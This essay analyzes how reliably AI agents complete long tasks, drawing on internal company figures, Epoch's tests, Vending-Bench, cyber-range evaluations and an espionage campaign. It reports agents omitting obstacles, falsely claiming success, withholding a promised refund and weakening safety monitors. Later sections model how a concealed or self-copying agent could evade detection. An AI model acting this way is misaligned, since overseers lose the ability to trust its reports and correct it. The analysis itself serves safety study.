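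Comparing a lone agent with a whole company would instead show whether removing people from a process makes it less reliable. A company deciding whether to remove them should compare an employee and the usual reviewers with an agent and whatever checks will remain. If the reviewers stay, the agent's work is still supervised.

Companies can also organize agents like an institution, with one writing code, a second reviewing it and a third auditing the results. Such a system should be compared with a team of people, but the number of agents is a poor guide to how many errors they catch. Several copies of one model may be less like an outside auditor than like the operator on the telephone, who trusts his colleague and misses half of the errors. The only way to determine how independent the reviewing agents are is to count the errors they catch.

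There is little human data for the longest tasks. METR's human times for them are mostly estimates of how long the tasks would take, which don't show how often people would fail. People also rarely work for months without anyone correcting them, so there are few real-world examples from which to calculate a failure rate.

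## How agents fare when left to work alone

In METR's tests, an agent gets a self-contained task and a program scores the result. Instructions for ordinary work may leave out something that everyone on the team knows, and it can take days to find out whether the result was right. Several organizations have measured agents on this kind of work, and the agents did much worse than benchmark horizons would suggest.

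### Success rates inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents finish the tasks its researchers give them without anyone intervening. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

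The kind of work affected agents' success at least as much as its length did. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for users.

Such differences probably explain why success fell so slowly as tasks got longer. If the hazard were constant, agents that finish 46 percent of tasks in the shorter band would finish about 21 percent (0.46²) of tasks twice as long, but they finished 35 percent. The longer band evidently still contained many tasks that suited them.

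An AI classifier judged the outcomes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the method, which OpenAI updated for the November comparison. In the September version, the classifier was itself an agent, and OpenAI sorted tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person. It excluded tasks whose true outcome the classifier could not establish, which can change the success rate considerably. If one task in five were uncertain, a success rate of 46 percent among the others would be consistent with an overall rate anywhere from 37 to 57 percent. The true figure might well be in the lower part of that range, since vaguely defined work is hard both to do and to judge.

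Agents finished many more tasks when people helped. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. Fortune (2026) described these as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but the hours are how long the tasks would take a person. If that proportion still held in October, the 35 percent of tasks that agents finished alone would be less than half of their successes, and their success rate with help would be above 70 percent. OpenAI's claim in September to have built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, also refers to work under human direction.

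Counting only unaided successes may slightly understate what the agents can do. If a researcher steps in after ten minutes to correct a small mistake, the run can no longer count as an unaided success, even if the agent would have found the mistake itself.

Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI warned. If half of their tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, agents would succeed 52 percent of the time at the October rates. If researchers learned to give them four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68 percent without any improvement in the agents. But people who trust agents more may also give them harder work, which would tend to lower the success rate. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. The doubling since March is therefore probably not all due to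 better choices of task, but we can't tell from the figures how much of it is.

Agents now do more work than people have time to watch. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day watching them could spend about ten minutes on each hour of agent work.

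Anthropic's figures are hard to compare with these. The company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. The estimate measures Claude's share of the work, weighted by human working time, so it does not show how often Claude fails.

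### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. Naam says benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them, while real work is much messier. At 80 percent success, benchmarks imply horizons for the same models that are 33 times as long as the one Naam derives for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google.

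Naam also estimated that the best models had a benchmark-based 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Both are far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in OpenAI's published table.

The 12-minute figure is roughly consistent with the table. A log-logistic curve through the two October success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. By this rough estimate, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80 percent horizon rose only slightly. That fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly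 from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But two points cannot determine the shape of a curve, and the 80 percent horizon is far outside the range they cover.

Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the comparison uses the wrong index. METR had not measured all the models, so Naam converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into METR horizons. The conversion could be badly off, but it does not seem to be the main source of the gap. Multiplying the internal horizons by 33 and 41 gives benchmark horizons of six to seven hours, close to the eight hours estimated earlier from METR's week-long horizon.

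Another objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible, as when a researcher asks an agent to find a bug that does not exist or to make an unworkable method work. Like broken tasks in a benchmark, these affect results most at high success rates. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, removing them from OpenAI's October figures and refitting the curve would raise the 80 percent horizon from 16 minutes to about 44, but would still leave a gap of about twelvefold.

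The third objection is that Anthropic, whose internal success rates Naam did not have, may be far ahead of the other two companies. Benchmark scores give little support for this. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in late October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied just behind them. But Naam's argument is that benchmark scores are a poor guide to real work, so the tie cannot rule out a large difference in practice.

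A difference in whose working time each organization uses could explain more of the gap than any of these. METR bases its hours on newcomers to the code, who in its small trial took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their code well, a three-hour task at OpenAI might count as 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale. Together with some tasks being impossible, this could account for most or all of the gap. METR's horizons and OpenAI's success rates would then be compatible, and the mistake would be to read METR's hours as those of an experienced employee.

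Whatever the explanation, the internal figures are more useful to a manager deciding what to leave to an agent, because the manager will judge a job's length by how long it takes existing staff and will give the agent some jobs that turn out to be impossible.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on some of the work that its own staff do. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet.

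Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the results if an employee had submitted it, even though the models met 65 percent of the requirements. The requirements they met tended to be the easier ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

The score depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has since partly automated that step of its work. Removing tasks that models can already do focuses the test on the remaining work, but makes it a worse guide to how much of Epoch's work agents can do overall.

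Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. This somewhat supports the objection that Anthropic has a larger lead in practical work than benchmarks suggest.

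On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious weakness in an agent working alone, because nobody else may be checking whether a result is good enough. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Work below the employee standard can still be useful, since many organizations pay for contractor-level work and finish it themselves.

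### A simulated day and a simulated business

The results so far concern separate tasks, but an agent with a job has to handle duties that change and interrupt one another. ORGWorld tests 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, where they must handle changing responsibilities and follow an organization's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent. Thirteen of the other models completed less than 20 percent.

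If every day carried the same independent risk of failure, Fable 5.2 would complete five workdays in a row 16 percent of the time, and a full month of 20 workdays about once in 1,400 attempts. In a real job, though, one failed day seldom gets a worker fired. How much it matters depends on whether the agent can fix its mistakes the next day, which separate one-day tests cannot measure.

Vending-Bench, introduced in 2025 by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tests agents on a long task in which the consequences of their decisions accumulate. An agent starts with 500 dollars and runs a simulated vending machine business, where it emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a fee of two dollars a day. Each of these jobs is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them sensibly over a run that can exceed 20 million tokens.

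In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging a net worth of about $2,218 at the end of its five runs. A person who did the same job for one run finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one of Claude's, the agent assumed an order had arrived before it had, could not restock the machine, and decided to close the business. The simulation had no way to close the business, so it kept charging the daily fee. The agent mistook the charges for a crime and tried to report them to the FBI.

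Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the agent's memory of the run filled up. A wrong belief about a delivery could start a breakdown, and agents rarely recovered. The average didn't reflect this, because a few very profitable runs can outweigh a breakdown. Someone who owned a single vending machine would care more about the chance of a breakdown than about the average.

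Later models did much better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a new version of the test, which lasts a simulated year, with an average of about 8,000 dollars from the same starting sum. It stayed coherent for the year but still did something its owner would want to know about. Andon Labs found that it had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, so withholding the refund improved its score.

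### Porting a large program in 11 days

Agents have finished some very large projects with little supervision. In 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* reports that the project had about 535,000 lines of Zig and that the move took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

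That comes to nearly 49,000 lines a day. Reading them at one line per second would have taken more than 13 hours, so no engineer could have read them all closely. The work was still supervised, but much more loosely than when a programmer approves each change.

A port suits an agent unusually well. The old program defines what the new one has to do, so the agent does not have to guess what users want. Tests written for the old version can often run against the new one, and Rust's compiler rejects code with many kinds of memory error. The work also divides into files and modules, so a mistake in one does not necessarily affect the others.

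Before the 11 days began, people had already done the work that is hardest to check automatically. They had designed Bun over several years, found out what its users needed and written the code to be ported. The port shows that agents can do a huge amount of sustained work when good checks exist. It gives little reason to expect the same when agents design a new product, because nobody has yet written down the right answer.

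### How agents fail

Agents that fail at long jobs may stop, repeat the same steps without progress, continue working from a false assumption, or report success. These failures differ mainly in how soon someone would notice them.

Stopping is often the least harmful way for an agent to fail, but it is not always obvious. In Arize's *Why better models don't fix every agent failure*, Stuart Sy, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described a system in which roughly one conversation in every 30 to 50 halted. No error message appeared, and no answer looked plainly wrong. If one conversation in 40 halts, a developer who tries the system 20 times has a 60 percent chance of seeing no halts. Once the system is in use, a simple timer could catch most such failures by raising an alarm when an agent has produced nothing for an hour.

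Loops are also fairly easy to detect from outside. An agent that keeps repeating an action uses up time and money without making progress, so a spending limit will eventually end the run. The vending agents' loops were harder to recognize because their increasingly desperate emails differed each time, but monitoring the bank balance or the number of items sold would still have revealed them.

A false belief is harder to detect, because the agent goes on producing work that looks normal. In Epoch's October test, for example, GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Even if its later steps were competent, the report would still have been wrong, and a reader who did not know about the budget would have had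 no obvious reason to doubt it.

The same kind of error can spread into other work. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Publication exposed the error within a day, but an agent that kept the results to itself and built further proofs on them would not have had that check.

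Falsely reporting success is even worse, because the agent's owner then has no reason to check the work. Suppose an agent fails at 20 of 100 tasks. Its success rate is 80 percent whether or not it reports the failures. If it stops and reports each one, the owner has 80 good results and a list of 20 tasks to give to someone else. If it reports success on all 100, the owner has 20 wrong results and doesn't know which they are. A later job that needs five of these results then has only about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) of starting with five correct ones.

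An agent can mislead its owner by leaving out what went wrong, even if everything it says is true. OpenAI found this problem when it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. The two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, so a reader might assume that the agent had used the file.

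Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This is encouraging because it suggests that the models can report obstacles when instructed to, but it means that the honesty of an agent's report can depend on the software a company uses as well as on the model. The tests also show that a model can get better at its tasks while getting worse at reporting what it failed to do. A supervisor who checks the work directly would benefit from the improvement, but one who relies on the agent's summary could end up worse off.

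Agents have already done serious damage at an AI company that had monitoring systems and specialists on hand. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments. It later restored the service with significant new restrictions, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The repairs disrupted the company's main business.

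Damage to the monitoring itself is harder to contain. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI, in an October 20 incident report, described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Until somebody repairs such a safeguard, a lack of warnings is no longer evidence that the other agents are working properly.

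## Harms that need only one success in many attempts

The success bar for an outcome is how often, or for how long, an agent must succeed for that outcome to happen. This bar is far lower for some harms than for ordinary work. A company that gives an agent 100 refund requests wants it to handle nearly all of them correctly, but a thief who uses an agent to attempt 100 break-ins may be satisfied with one success. A 1 percent success rate is profitable for the thief if the 99 failures use few resources and lead nobody to the thief.

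When an attacker needs only one success, the arithmetic behind error compounding works in the attacker's favor. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. By the same arithmetic, an agent that succeeds in 1 percent of independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts.

### Horizons at low success rates

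A 50 percent time horizon understates what an agent can do for someone who can try many times. The 10 percent or 1 percent horizon is more relevant, because one success in 10 or 100 runs may be enough. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the three curves used earlier give these task lengths:

| Success rate | Independent attempts for an even chance | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.86 |
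|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 10 percent | 7 | 133 hours | 296 hours | 515 hours |
| 1 percent | 69 | 266 hours | 939 hours | 8,400 hours |

The 1 percent horizon is nearly seven working weeks even with a constant hazard, and about four working years on the log-logistic curve. METR has no tasks close to that length, so the thirtyfold difference comes entirely from the choice of curve.

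The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes time horizons for cybersecurity tasks at 80 percent success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes under a tight token limit. Nobody has checked whether the curves above also fit AISI's tasks, but if they do, the same model's 10 percent horizon would be between 3 and 17 hours.

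### Failures that come together, and what they cost

An agent usually gets the same outcome each time it attempts the same task, so the number of targets can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose an agent always gets into 5 percent of targets and never into the rest. Thirty attempts on one randomly chosen target have a 5 percent chance of success, but one attempt on each of 30 randomly chosen targets gives a 79 percent chance of at least one success. Spreading attempts across targets helps a thief who will rob anyone, though less so if the targets all have the same defenses, and it doesn't help a spy who wants one particular company's secrets.

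An attacker who keeps failing with one model may also succeed when a better one comes out. A target that withstands 100 attempts by this year's agents may still be vulnerable to later ones, and the attacker can return to it then.

Attempts cost money, too. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 for a successful attack on a simulated company network. If failures cost the same, an attacker who succeeded 1 percent of the time would spend about $16,800 per success. That would make robbing individual bank accounts unprofitable, but it is a small expense for a spy agency or for criminals extorting a large company. Failures may cost more than successes, because an agent that never succeeds keeps going until it reaches its spending limit.

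Time is less of an obstacle, because an attacker with enough money can run all the attempts at once. The median successful attack took 15.4 hours, so 100 attempts of that length would take 64 days if run one after another.

### The race with detection

Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defender catches and stops the attacker with probability d. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the attacker can try again. Let P be the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds. The attacker either succeeds now or, with probability 1 − p − d, is back at the start with the same chance P as before:

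P = p + (1 − p − d)P

Moving the terms with P to one side gives P(p + d) = p, and so

P = p / (p + d)

If p is 5 percent, the attacker has a 33 percent chance of eventual success when d is 10 percent and a 91 percent chance when d is 0.5 percent. Only the ratio of p to d matters, so an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can be as dangerous as one that succeeds once in 20, if defenders notice its failures one-fiftieth as often.

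| Success per attempt (p) | d = 10 percent | d = 5 percent | d = 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 33 percent | 50 percent | 91 percent |
| 1 percent | 9 percent | 17 percent | 67 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent | 17 percent |

Detection alone cannot reduce an agent's overall chance of success below p, its chance of success on each attempt, because the first attempt may succeed. If p is 5 percent, the agent still has a 5 percent chance even when the defender catches every failed attempt. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the defender must also lower p. If p is 0.1 percent, catching one failed attempt in ten is enough.

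The formula allows unlimited attempts. If an attacker has money for only ten and p is 5 percent, the attacker succeeds 39 percent of the time when d is 0.5 percent and 27 percent of the time when d is 10 percent. Detection makes less difference than it does with unlimited attempts, because even at the lower d the attacker runs out of money before succeeding or being caught 57 percent of the time.

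Differences between targets also lower the odds of success. If half of all targets are impossible and the agent has a 10 percent chance per attempt against the others, its average chance is still 5 percent. With d at 0.5 percent, an attacker who keeps trying one randomly chosen target then succeeds 48 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent if the chance were 5 percent per attempt against every target.

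Catching an attacker counts toward d only if it ends the attempts. If half of the attackers who are caught open new accounts and keep trying, a 10 percent detection rate has the same effect as a 5 percent rate, and the chance of eventual success rises from 33 to 50 percent.

### Many targets and many actors

When several attackers work separately, each runs its own race. The chance that at least one of N attackers succeeds is

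1 − (d/(p + d))^N

With p at 5 percent and d at 10 percent, one attacker has a 33 percent chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent among five attackers and 98 percent among ten. The figures for five and ten assume that catching one attacker does nothing to stop the others. If the first detection stopped them all, the chance would stay at 33 percent however many there were. Similarly, trying more targets helps a single attacker a great deal if each defender acts alone, but much less if the first defender to notice warns the rest.

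A company that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes counter many attacks at once by closing accounts or adding a safeguard that affects every user. Nobody can do that with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found in 2025 that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on cyber tasks, and later measured a smaller gap. Attackers already use them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to free attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

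### An espionage campaign with about 30 targets

The best-documented real case is from September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the success rate was about 15 percent. Few employers would accept that rate, but it was enough to get the group into organizations whose secrets it wanted.

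Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Those minutes mattered because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But checking was easy, since trying a login shows whether it works. An attacker who can check results this easily can discard the failures and keep the successes, whereas a company that asks an agent for market research may have no quick way to tell good reports from bad ones.

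The campaign was therefore not unsupervised, and it does not establish that Claude could have done the same alone. But it shows that a group needs little reliability if it has many targets and a person to sort the results.

Anthropic wrote that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the following ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organizations. This ended the campaign, but the group had already taken data, and there were signs that it had handed its access to other teams. The case cannot be used to estimate d, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models and campaigns that go unnoticed are not reported.

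### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI measures how often agents succeed without human help by running them repeatedly against simulated company networks. It counts a run as a success only if the agent reaches the final goal.

| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
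| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI estimates that the 32 steps of The Last Ones would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of the model completed an average of 22 steps. Three of the ten runs completed all 32, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. A program that scores only the final goal counts those seven runs as failures, but an attacker who gets more than halfway through a company's network may already have found something worth stealing.

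In April, the best success rate any model had achieved was 3 in 10. An employer would find that rate too low for almost anything, but an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Eight months later, the distinction hardly mattered in AISI's tests, because two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network they got through, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin, AISI had spent five months preparing it and had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are far more than an attacker needs, but they are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, so they do not establish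 the near-perfect reliability that some employers need.

These tests measure p much better than d. The two earlier networks had no active defenders, and agents paid no penalty for setting off alerts. Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and that neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack. An attack of the median length, 15.4 hours, would give a security team most of a day to notice it.

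Other features of the test could bias the result in either direction. AISI turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. But the network was small and had none of the forgotten old systems that often make real companies vulnerable. AISI also noted that better software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the agents' results.

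The company Irregular, which tests the cyber abilities of AI models, reports both average success rates and the number of challenges a model solved at least once. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, gives average success rates of 63 percent on easy challenges against real software and hardware, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones. It also reports that the model solved 20 of a separate set of 22 narrower challenges at least once. The second measure is more useful to a defender, who has to worry about the best of many attempts. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor its predecessor solved any challenge in the top category, and retrying doesn't help when the chance of success is zero.

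Attacks outside the laboratory seem to have increased more slowly than test scores. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. By November 24, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers were using known weaknesses, and their AI tools gave them no new abilities but made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. One would expect cheaper attempts against the least protected targets when a low success rate is enough. The NCSC's account does not include how many attempts failed, so readers cannot use it to estimate a success rate.

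### Rare behavior in models used billions of times

People use the most popular models so often that even very unlikely behavior will probably happen somewhere. A developer who tests 1,000 typical prompts and gets no dangerous answers can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent, which could still mean as many as about 3 million dangerous answers in a billion uses. If the true rate is one in ten million, the test has about a one in 10,000 chance of finding a dangerous answer, but a billion uses would produce about 100 of them.

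In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt in a small test would lead to a bad answer, which they call the elicitation probability. They could calculate it from the probabilities the model assigned to particular words, or sample many answers to the same prompt and count the bad ones. This gave them more information than recording only whether each prompt led to a bad answer, because a prompt that looks harmless after one answer may produce a bad one once in 10,000 tries.

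Much of the risk usually comes from the few worst prompts, so the researchers took the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolated how the maximum would grow with more prompts. They assumed that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing a bad answer (10⁻⁶) and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴), the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of 10^−2.67, or one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 will have a chance of 10^−1.78, or one in 60. Developers could therefore use a test of 1,000 prompts that produced no bad answers to predict that a larger set will contain a prompt with a one in 60 chance of producing one.

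The researchers checked such forecasts against the actual results for larger sets of prompts, most of them requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 percent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolated from average behavior. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

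The method also worked for the model's own choices. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions telling the model to assist in fields such as sales or medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Its forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

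The total risk over all uses can be high even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 10 million prompts has a one in a million chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 99.995 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, but forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses requires a millionfold extrapolation. In the example above, the formula would give the worst prompt in a billion a 45 percent chance of producing a bad answer, but no experiment has checked a forecast that far out. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, so a forecast based on ordinary use would probably underestimate the risk from them.

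Choosing a harmful action on a multiple-choice question is also very different from carrying it out. An agent that decides to copy itself elsewhere still has to do it, and someone may stop it. The forecasts estimate how often attempts might begin, but whether harm comes before detection also depends on how those attempts end. Heavy use gives the developer more chances to detect an attempt. If a billion uses produce 100 attempts and the developer's monitoring has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing each one, it has a 99.4 percent chance of noticing at least one. This helps if early attempts do little damage, but not if the first one is catastrophic.

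### Which harms have a low success bar

The success bar depends on how many attempts are possible and what happens after a failure:

| Outcome | What has to succeed | Most relevant measure |
|---|---|---|
| An agent does a company's routine work | Nearly every run | Horizon at 98 or 99 percent |
| Criminals rob whichever victims they can | A few runs in 100, on any target | Horizon at 1 to 10 percent, and cost per attempt |
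| Spies break into one chosen organization | One run on that target before they are stopped | p/(p + d) for that target |
| A model gives someone dangerous instructions | One answer among all its uses | Rate per use times number of uses |
| An agent secretly acts against its developer | Possibly the first attempt | Success rate on the first attempt |

The last case is different because a failure may expose the agent's intentions. If the developer would notice any failed attempt and then shut down or retrain every copy, d equals 1 − p and the formula gives P = p. The agent gets only one try, so it needs to be about as reliable as a good employee, and the compounding argument applies fully. But if its failures look like ordinary mistakes, it can make many attempts, and a 1 percent success rate may be enough.

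Martin reported in September 2026 that models built by Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had got into real computer systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. In August, AISI described a case in its own testing in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, and called the behavior "possible, sustained, and new". AISI's security team noticed it, but the word "sustained" suggests that the agents could continue after the first attempt, even in tests that specialists had set up to study them. An agent doing routine office work may have fewer people watching it, so similar failures could be harder to notice.

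Some harms also take more than one success. An agent can get into another company's computers by succeeding once in many attempts, but if it aims to stay there, it then has to keep operating while people look for it.

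## Harms that need an agent to keep operating

The compounding argument is strongest for harms that take months of continuous operation. An agent that had escaped its owner's control would have to pay for computers, replace any it lost and avoid whoever was looking for it. An agent pursuing a hidden aim inside a company would have to do its normal work every day without revealing that aim.

### Errors that expose a concealed project

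Ordinary projects survive many errors. An agent that takes 100 actions a day and gets 1 percent of them wrong makes about 180 errors in 180 days. If each takes an hour to fix, the project loses about an hour a day and still gets finished.

If the agent is hiding its purpose and one error in 50 reveals it to somebody, the agent's chance of getting through all 180 errors without exposure is 2.6 percent (0.98^180). To have an even chance, it would have to reduce that rate to about one error in 260. Recovery rescues many ordinary runs, for example when an agent restores a file it deleted, but it helps little here because the agent cannot make a person forget what they saw.

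Old errors can also expose an agent long after it makes them, because logs and payment records last. Suppose the agent leaves one trace a day, and investigators have a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing any given trace on any given day. If each trace disappeared overnight, the agent would have an 84 percent chance of staying undetected for 180 days. If every trace remained, the agent would more likely than not be exposed by day 37, and its chance of staying undetected for 180 days would be about one in 12 million. The daily risk of exposure can therefore rise throughout a concealed project, even if the agent makes errors at a steady rate.

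These figures hold only if someone is looking and would understand what they found. Agents malfunction often enough that a supervisor might mistake a revealing action for an ordinary error.

### Replacing agents that fail

An agent that can copy itself can keep operating even if no single copy lasts long. Whether it does depends on how many working successors each instance, or running copy, leaves before it fails. A cold virus persists in the same way, although each infection ends within a couple of weeks.

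Mathematicians study this with branching processes, which they developed to describe how family lines grow or die out. If instances leave an average of one successor or fewer, the population eventually dies out, unless every instance leaves exactly one. If the average is above one, the population may last indefinitely, but it can still die out early through bad luck.

Let q be the chance that one instance's line eventually dies out. If the instance leaves k successors, all k of their lines must die out too, which has probability q^k when the lines are independent. Suppose the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events, with an average of m. Averaging q^k over all possible values of k gives

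q = e^(m(q − 1))

The smallest solution for q is the chance that a line goes extinct, which is about 0.69 when m is 1.2. About 30 percent of instances leave no successor, and the other lines that die out do so in later generations. With ten independent lines, the chance that at least one survives is about 98 percent (1 − 0.69^10).

| Average successors | One line survives | At least one of ten lines survives |
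|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 1.1 | 18 percent | 86 percent |
| 1.2 | 31 percent | 98 percent |
| 1.5 | 58 percent | more than 99.9 percent |

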